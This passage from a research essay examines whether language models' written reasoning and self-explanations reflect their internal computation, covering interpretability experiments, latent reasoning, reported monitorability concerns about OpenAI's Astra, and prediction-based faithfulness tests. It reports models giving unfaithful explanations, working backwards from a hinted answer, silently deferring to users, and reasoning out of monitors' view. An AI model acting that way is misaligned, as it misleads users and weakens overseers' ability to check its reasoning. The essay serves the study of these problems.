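The third kind of continuation looks most like rationalization. In one case, the model was adding 252 and 175. When it was about to add 100, the researchers changed that 100 to 500. The model continued with "252 + 500 - 325" and reached 427, the correct answer. Choosing to subtract 325 requires knowing that 500 was too much, but the text gives no reason for the subtraction.

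The open corrections are ambiguous. The model may have checked the altered step and found it wrong, or it may already have had the final answer and corrected the step because it would not lead there. Kang and colleagues point out that the text reads the same in both cases.

These results also show that a test that checks only the final answer can miss that a model used its working. In 44 of the 60 continuations, the model detected the error in its working and corrected it. It followed the error to the end in only two, so a researcher who counted unchanged answers would wrongly conclude that the model hardly used its working.

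### When the test changes what it measures

If a model notices that a number is wrong, it may stop relying on that number. The experiment would then measure how the model treats reasoning it finds suspicious, which could be quite different from how it treats its own. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second step, where 511 had been changed to 611.

First, they changed the number inside the model instead of in the text. They let the model read the correct number, then replaced its activations at a single layer with those for the altered number. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 usually led the model to write the altered result, while earlier and later ones usually did not. The researchers suggest that the early layers check the working for errors. On this account, a change in the middle layers comes after the check but before the model has computed the next number, while a change near the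 end comes too late to affect it.

In their other experiment, the researchers changed the model's attention pattern, the weights it computes at each layer to set how much information to take from each earlier word. They recorded patterns from 20 other additions that they had left unaltered, then forced the model to use those patterns while it read altered working. The model wrote the altered result 73.3% of the time (by coincidence, the same figure as for the corrections above), compared with 21.1% when it set its own attention. With patterns recorded from altered additions, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

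This suggests that in an undisturbed addition the model takes 511 from the written text, and that it attends elsewhere when the number seems wrong. A researcher who saw only the 21.1% would underestimate how much the step normally matters. But 73.3% isn't the true figure either, because forcing the attention, like strong steering, puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Most of the other steps that showed this pattern showed it less clearly.

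The opposite error is also possible. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others in which changing an internal representation activated a pathway that the model did not normally use. The change altered the output, so the representation looked like a cause even though it was not one in ordinary runs.

### Following a computation from the inside

Researchers can reduce this problem by first tracing an ordinary run, then intervening only to check what they found. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for part of the network that breaks its activity into "features", each active only for certain kinds of input, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next word, and drew the result as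 a diagram. They then suppressed or boosted features in the original model to see whether the output changed as they expected from the diagram.

When Claude added 36 and 59, the diagram showed parallel paths. Some features used the rough size of the numbers to estimate the sum at about 92. Others used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

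The researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the diagram doesn't show Claude using it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately, while being trained to predict text. Nisbett and Wilson proposed something similar about people. The answer 95 fits both methods, as with the two calculators that add in different ways, so the researchers could tell that the explanation was wrong only by looking inside the model.

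In another case, the researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, a calculation it can't do unaided, and told it that someone had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4. According to the diagram, Claude got the 0.8 from the hint, using the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to find a cosine that would give that answer. The cosine is actually about 0.755, which makes the answer 3. When the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, the diagram showed Claude working forwards to 0.8, as it had written.

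This experiment let the researchers trace one false step in one explanation back to the hint that produced it, which most of the earlier hint experiments did not allow.

But the method has serious gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The substitute network only approximates the original, so part of each computation remains unexplained. The diagrams also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information passed from one word to another but not why attention connected those words. In Kang and colleagues' addition problems, the response to an altered digit seemed to take place in those patterns. Each diagram covers only one word of output, so fully explaining a long chain of thought would take thousands of diagrams.

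### Explaining before or after the decision

A developer can also change whether the explanation comes before or after the action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that take in camera images and control a car or a robot arm. Many such models describe the scene and reason about it before they act. With *c* for the image and instructions, *t* for the text and *a* for the action, the two orders are:

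think, then act: *p*(*t* | *c*) × *p*(*a* | *c*, *t*)

decide, then explain: *p*(*a* | *c*) × *p*(*t* | *c*, *a*)

These are the reasoner and the rationalizer from the earlier equation, which correlations alone could not distinguish. Lin and colleagues trained models to generate text and actions in a particular order, so here the order could affect how well the models drove.

In models that reasoned before deciding, researchers replaced the reasoning with a false version and left the image unchanged. The navigation F1 score, which combines the share of the model's decisions that were right with the share of the right decisions that it made, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The text had a large influence on the driving decisions, even with the road in view. But if the false reasoning also named the wrong manoeuvre, the model may have copied it. The result shows that the model follows reasoning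 someone else has written in place of its own, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model's own reasoning, written from the same image, affects its decisions.

To measure smaller effects, the researchers compared the probability of the correct decision with the text in place and with padding instead (*t′*):

contribution of the text = log *p*(*a* | *c*, *t*) − log *p*(*a* | *c*, *t′*)

If blanking out the text lowers that probability from 80% to 40%, the contribution is log 2, or about 0.69. Zero means the text made no difference, and a negative number means it lowered the probability. They measured the image's contribution the same way, by replacing the image with a black frame.

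In both driving and robot manipulation, models that decided first did better than models that thought first and models that gave no explanation. They also relied more on the image. Reasoning first helped weaker models, but it did nothing for stronger ones or made them worse. Lin and colleagues caution that the decide-first and think-first models differed in their training as well as in the order they used when running. They therefore also took a model trained to think first and made it decide first, although a model may do badly simply because the order is unfamiliar.

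If a model fixes its action before it writes the first word of an explanation, every explanation it gives is a rationalization. The explanation can still be true, because the model can draw on the same image and on activations left over from the decision. Explanations written during training can also influence later decisions, because learning to explain good driving may change what the model detects in an image.

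### Models that don't write their steps down

Some models take their intermediate steps in activations and never put them into words. At the end of a run, a model called Coconut feeds its activations back in where an ordinary model would add a word, and does this for a fixed number of steps before it writes an answer:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ)

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

Here *x* is the question, *F* is a run of the model, and *h*ₜ is the list of activations at the end of step *t*, which researchers call a latent thought. The function *g* turns *h*ₜ into the next input *e*ₜ₊₁, sometimes leaving it unchanged. Developers train Coconut to do this on written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with latent thoughts. A similar model, CODI, learns by compressing its own written reasoning.

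Earlier researchers had tried to interpret these thoughts. In puzzles about finding a route through a network, Coconut's thoughts seemed to hold several routes at once and then narrow them down. In arithmetic, CODI's seemed to contain the intermediate results. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in models that lacked the supposed mechanism. One was trained on Coconut's schedule but used learned placeholders instead of fed-back activations, so no thought could build on the one before. It showed the same narrowing of routes, and in arithmetic its placeholders matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did.

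They then removed the thoughts altogether and measured accuracy:

| Model | Route puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's thoughts looked like a search for a route, but it solved the puzzles just as well without them. They mattered a great deal in arithmetic. Oddly, removing the thoughts made the model in the last row better at arithmetic, so they were influencing its answers, but on balance for the worse.

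A model might have a backup method that takes over when its thoughts are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also inserted the thoughts from one question while the model answered another. In the route puzzles, this did not move the model towards the first question's answer. In arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts moved both Coconut and CODI strongly towards it. The main experiments used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, so they provide little evidence about how a large model would use such thoughts.

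Aswal and colleagues describe latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". A verbal account of how Coconut did a sum has to come separately, either from the model afterwards or from a tool that translates activations into words. The model's account could draw on the latent thoughts, because the model can use them when it produces later words, but the design doesn't ensure that it will. Researchers also lose some control over their experiments. Kang and colleagues could change 511 to 611 and know exactly which mistake they had introduced. Researchers can delete a latent thought or swap it for another, but inserting a particular false step is much harder.

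### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as "recurrent depth" and says OpenAI used it for part of the model.

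A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that it can do more by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Recurrent depth sends the activations through some of the same layers again before the model writes the next word. A model with 40 layers that repeats 20 of them once does 60 layers of computation in sequence between words. Unlike Coconut, a recurrent-depth model still writes its steps, but it can do more between them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a rough measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

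OpenAI disputed the alarm. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several researchers said that it had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki said the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the introduction to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of a technical article on Astra. Several critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) that he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

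Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The cause is disputed. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the change to greater intelligence, not architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), which 华尔街见闻 translated, similarly argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its reasoning.

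Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could do more without a chain of thought if their underlying network was better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture had the same effect. Measuring how much the loops contributed in Astra would require comparing two versions that differ only in their loops. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

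The ability to reason without writing weakens some of the reassuring evidence about written reasoning. METR found that models almost always showed their working when they used a clue too hard to solve without writing, but fewer clues will be too hard for a model that can do more in its activations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" (quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). If so, Astra may not need the derivations it writes for such problems.

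### Three views of where the reasoning happens

Even ordinary models may do most of their reasoning in activations. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should assume so by default, and compares three hypotheses:

- Reasoning happens mainly in the activations, and the text is a partial report of it. If so, models should often settle on intermediate results before or without writing them, and changing activations should change the reasoning even when the text is missing or unfaithful.
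- Reasoning happens mainly in the text. If so, changing the text should have the strongest effect on the answer, and the model should settle on an answer at about the point where its text does.
- Models do better mainly because they get more computation, in whatever form. If so, other ways of spending the same computation should help about as much as written steps.

As evidence for the first view, Wang cites written reasoning that leaves out what influenced the answer, probes that read an answer before the model writes it, and experiments in which steering a few features improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Wang gives most weight to interventions that hold the amount of computation constant, and concedes that many interventions on activations don't.

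Good evidence supports the other two views in some settings. Written steps can determine the answer when a task requires them or a developer forces the answer to depend on them. Lin and colleagues' driving models failed when their text was false. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of a chain of thought when meaningless filler replaces it, as the third view predicts, although Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from their dots. Wang treats such cases as exceptions to a default. How exceptional they are depends on how often people use models for work that is too long to do without writing out steps, as much programming and mathematics is.

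Some of the support for Wang's preferred view is also weaker than it looks. Aswal and colleagues found apparent signs of latent reasoning in models that lacked the mechanism those signs were supposed to reveal, and Coconut's route puzzles show that a pattern can be easy to read yet have no effect. Kang and colleagues' result suggests that altering the written reasoning can itself make a model stop using it, so an unchanged answer may not show that the model ignored the original reasoning.

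Wang objects that the third view can explain almost any result after the fact by saying that more computation helped. A similar objection applies to the first view, which allows the text to report the reasoning, affect it or do neither, depending on the case. But Wang says the first view would be undermined by repeated experiments, with computation held constant, in which changing the text moved answers more than matching changes to the activations did, or in which extra computation alone produced the same gains.

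An experiment comparing changes to the text with changes to the activations would be hard to make fair. Text affects an answer only through the activations it produces, so a researcher who can set the activations directly can reproduce any effect of the text and many other effects. There is also no obvious way to match the sizes of the two changes. Changing 511 to 611 is a small, definite change to the text, but nobody knows what change to the activations would count as equally small.

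## Tests of whether an explanation predicts behaviour in other cases

If Ben orders juice at a café, "he was thirsty" and "he likes juice" both fit his order, but they predict different orders once there is free water on the table. Researchers test language models' explanations in a similar way. They show an observer a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then ask the observer to predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps observers predict correctly.

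Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe a case in which two models gave the same answer but different reasons. They asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether an employee was likely to leave her company soon. She was between 31 and 40, had a bachelor's degree, and had spent less than three years in a badly paid entry-level sales job. Both models predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the biggest risk, while Claude stressed that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education.

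Each explanation fits both models' original answers. The researchers then changed the employee's profile to include a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2's answer changed to staying, while Claude's answer was still that she would leave. Five other models, acting as observers, all predicted these answers correctly when given the explanation from the model that was answering, but incorrectly when given the other model's explanation.

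Predicting behaviour in other cases is a stricter test than fitting the original answer, because the explainer knows that answer but not which details the researchers will change or how the model will respond. Recovering the original action from a trace, as Recon does, is also easier, because the trace can just describe the action in other words.

### How much an explanation adds

An observer can often guess the new answer from the old one. Mayne and colleagues therefore had each observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and calculated what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

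gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, observers predicted correctly 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, an improvement of 9.55 percentage points. The largest possible improvement was 27.5 points, so the gain is 9.55 / 27.5, or 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean that observers with explanations were always right, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made their predictions worse. The gain is a net figure, so an explanation that corrects a wrong prediction is cancelled out by one that makes a correct prediction wrong.

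The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh contained dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the first six, the researchers took both questions in each pair from the dataset and chose pairs that differed in at most two details. This avoided impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40, which an earlier method had produced.

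On average, every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. Explanations from larger Qwen models helped more than those from smaller ones, but there was no such trend among the commercial models. The gain varied more by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse overall.

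Some of the shortfall from 100% arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which no observer can fully predict. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that the explanations gave. This randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### The principle of not swerving

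In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues, it will hit a barrier and kill its passengers: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, with the explanation that a car that can't brake should generally keep to its path rather than swerve into pedestrians.

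The researchers then swapped the genders, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The principle it had stated does not depend on gender, so it cannot explain the change. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, since both spared the women, but two choices are too few to establish such a preference, and each model answered each question only once. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction and made the same reversal, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the researchers picked this example from about a thousand pairs.

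In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. It called her occupation the dominant factor and did not mention race or marital status. When the researchers made her Black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less. Both details changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. Across all the income questions, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race or sex had changed, but more likely when education or occupation had. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant details, and are not hiding a bias.

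Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. Some may have been useless rather than misleading, because the count doesn't exclude cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

### Who makes the prediction

The gain depends on the observer as well as the explanation. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five observers, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, from 79.4% to 84.2%. These are gains of 34% and 23% by the same formula. The weaker observers predicted changes too often. When the model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. An explanation might therefore help just by reminding observers that the model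 had an argument for its first answer.

Explanations may help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but with 700 questions, that difference could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but a persuasive detail could mislead them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

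In the same study, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. Predictions improved by an average of about 30 points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one, though some of this may be because the observers guessed more often. Explanations that GPT-4 and two other models wrote after answering helped slightly more than their chains of thought. Hong and Roth point out that an explanation can improve predictions and still be post-hoc.

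In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a chain of thought from the model Llama-3-8B on questions about Wikipedia passages improved predictions of its other answers by 24.0 points, while an explanation written afterwards improved them by only 3.2. Llama's chain of thought also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that wasn't specific to Llama, presumably about what the passage did and didn't contain.

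An observer may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models explanations of how a program sorted texts into categories. In one task, the categories were dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that category. The observers averaged 71.2% with either explanation, probably because they could sort most of the texts without help.

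In an earlier study, Poché and other researchers replaced category names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop observers from relying on what they already knew. In a later study, Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It did better than all the real explanations of the same type, although it contained no information about how the program worked.

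Mayne and colleagues subtract how well observers predict behaviour without the explanation from how well they predict it with the explanation, so prior knowledge alone can't produce a gain. But an observer who thinks the answer is obvious can ignore a good explanation, which hides its value.

### Borrowing another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family. The other model had given the same answer to the same question but had no information about how the first model had reached it, so its explanation is a rationalization based only on the context and the action. The table gives the normalized gain for the three best models in each family.

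| Family | Own explanations | Explanations from other families | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what made an explanation useful did not require access to the first model's reasoning. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that observers who had not read the job application gave much the same reasons as the people who had.

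Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining tenth to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of that tenth could come from the model's chain of thought, which the observer hadn't seen. However, the Gemma models had no separate reasoning text and still had a small advantage.

A simpler explanation is that a model's general tendencies shape both its decision and its explanation, as they could for the person who had hated noisy streets for years. A model that gives a lot of weight to how long people have been in a job will tend to mention this when it explains a prediction, whether or not it has any access to how it made that prediction. The outsider was also at a disadvantage because it was explaining its own answer, and had not studied the first model's past answers or tried to describe how that model thinks.

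It is hard to separate a model's tendencies from its memory of a decision. If a model answers without hidden reasoning and explains itself afterwards, a second copy that reads the same question and answer will compute the same activations, even if a researcher typed the answer. The first copy therefore has no memory of the decision that the second lacks. A person who has just made a choice, by contrast, may remember making it, while someone shown a record of the choice does not.

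Other researchers set stricter standards for self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can predict its own behaviour by working out what it would answer. An outsider can't easily do this, but the model only has to do the task again, without examining how it does it. The paper also describes Song and colleagues' proposal to count a model's self-reports as introspection only if they are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

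The evidence from other tests is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models largely explained their apparent advantage in reporting on themselves. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. This setting controls how random a model's output is.

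### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Answers to questions about income or heart disease usually have sensible reasons that an outsider could guess. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for behaviour that is harder to explain. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had another model flag anything unexpected. An AI agent then looked for the cause by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and counting how often the behaviour still occurred. Another model checked whether the experiments supported the agent's conclusion.

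In one conversation, a user asked for an explanation of animation code that included a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, giving it as 2 to 9 for this example. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

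The agent also tested other explanations. The surrounding code wasn't responsible, because Gemma made the error just as often when it saw the function alone. A comment that correctly explained what the inputs did only reduced the error rate to 73%. Naming the inputs "upper" and "lower" produced the error 57% of the time. Gemma often worked through the arithmetic correctly and then gave a range that contradicted it, so the names seem to have influenced its answer more than the calculation did.

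Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, behaved much like the participants in the stocking experiment. Given a prompt to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and it described the show as a big hit in its chain of thought. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations. One answers questions about them, another describes them in words, and the third lists the concepts they seem to represent. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its AUC for Gemma was 0.814 with only the conversation and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Changing the predictor or the settings didn't produce an improvement either.

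The tools' outputs often included both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever the connection between them. The researchers examined the tool that describes activations in words on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The predictor requested descriptions for these claims, and at least one stated the causal link in only three cases (0.6%). Of all the descriptions it requested, 0.02% stated the link.

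Without that link, the predictor had to supply one, which could itself be a rationalization. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set for themselves, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor attributed the choice to his fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had predicted correctly when given only the conversation.

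The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because these would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to predict. So the result doesn't count against methods that trace a computation and then test the trace by suppressing parts of the computation.

### Training models to explain themselves

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own earlier responses and asked whether a particular edit would have changed them, then trained the models on the measured results. The trained models made better predictions about new conversations, including ones from a different source, and about planted hints, which had not been part of the training.

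Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing a user's opinion would have changed its verdict on a personal dispute. After training, it said so in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. When asked why it had reached a verdict, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't, so the model had learned to report this influence but not to identify when it occurred. A much larger Qwen model did better, with rates of 61% and 31%. On the odd behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

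Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model learns to predict its own behaviour better than another model does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on experiments about Qwen, and repeated this with experiments about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model being studied did. An earlier study with the same two models had found a self-prediction advantage on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training when the behaviours are this varied.

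These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, but the two studies tested different behaviour. When a model predicts someone's income, it probably uses details that it would also mention in an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviours for being surprising, which would exclude many cases where the obvious explanation is right. Explanations of these behaviours from models without special training didn't help observers at all.

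Another approach trains a model to write more predictive chains of thought. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read a chain of thought and predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought, up to ten times, until the prediction was right. They then trained the first model on the successful versions.

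This raised the second model's score for detecting the influence of planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, by 35 points. The score combines the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the model identified correctly. On one dataset, the share of influenced answers it detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

With general questions, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one, accuracy rose by about 2 points. The 35 and the 2 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The smaller improvement was not always due to better explanations. On two of the four main datasets, observers who saw no chain of thought also improved, because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

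Training on one kind of question did not help with the other. It also helped little with cues that argued against an answer, raising the score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one.

The training may also have changed how the model decides. In one example, a user who had eaten her husband's last donut suggested that it wasn't a big deal. The original model noted her opinion and agreed with her, but didn't say that it had influenced the answer. The trained model argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." This might describe what the original model had been doing silently, or the trained model might have learned a new procedure of working out its own view and then deferring to the user's. Its answers would be easier to predict in either case.

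### Predictive but false, true but unhelpful

An explanation can predict behaviour well and still misdescribe the process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one would lead an observer to expect 95, and correct totals for other sums. Checking Claude's answers would reveal that this explanation is wrong only if its actual method made mistakes that carrying would not. An explanation can also predict well without giving a reason. For example, "He always orders juice" may be the best guide to Ben's next order.

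A true explanation may not help anyone predict behaviour in other cases. In a dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen one option "arbitrarily" because the instructions required a choice. If this was true, nobody could have used it to predict the model's next choice, so the explanation would have earned no credit in a test of prediction.

A true explanation may also depend on beliefs that the observer doesn't know. Mayne and colleagues cite the example of a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs.

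The result also depends on how the questions are altered. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain for Qwen3-32B fell as the two questions in a pair differed in more details. An explanation that predicts behaviour in similar cases may therefore fail in less similar ones, and a misleading explanation may pass if nobody changes the detail it leaves out. For example, the principle of not swerving would have passed any test that kept the men in the car and the women on the crossing.

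### When prediction is enough

For many purposes, a user only needs to know what a model will do. A programmer who learns that Gemma misreads inputs named "max" and "min" can rename them without knowing how the names affect the calculation. A loan applicant may only want to know whether a larger deposit would change the decision. For Dennett, an explanation that predicted every possible case would leave nothing out. But no test covers every case, so a user can rely on a predictive explanation only in cases reasonably similar to the ones tested.

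An average gain is less useful when the question concerns one influence. An applicant who suspects that her race affected the decision needs to know what would have happened if only her race had been different. An explanation that cites her occupation may predict most other decisions correctly and still be wrong about that case. Even a correct prediction isn't enough to show a court that someone *intended* to discriminate, because race can influence a choice without being a reason the person acted on.

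Researchers who can run a model don't need an explanation to predict its answer to an altered question, because they can ask it the question. Karvonen and colleagues observe that explanations matter most where no clean experiment is possible, such as when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. A good record on questions that researchers can check is at best indirect evidence that explanations are accurate in such cases. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether models explain themselves as accurately when they have an incentive to hide their reasons, because their questions gave the models no clear incentive to do so.
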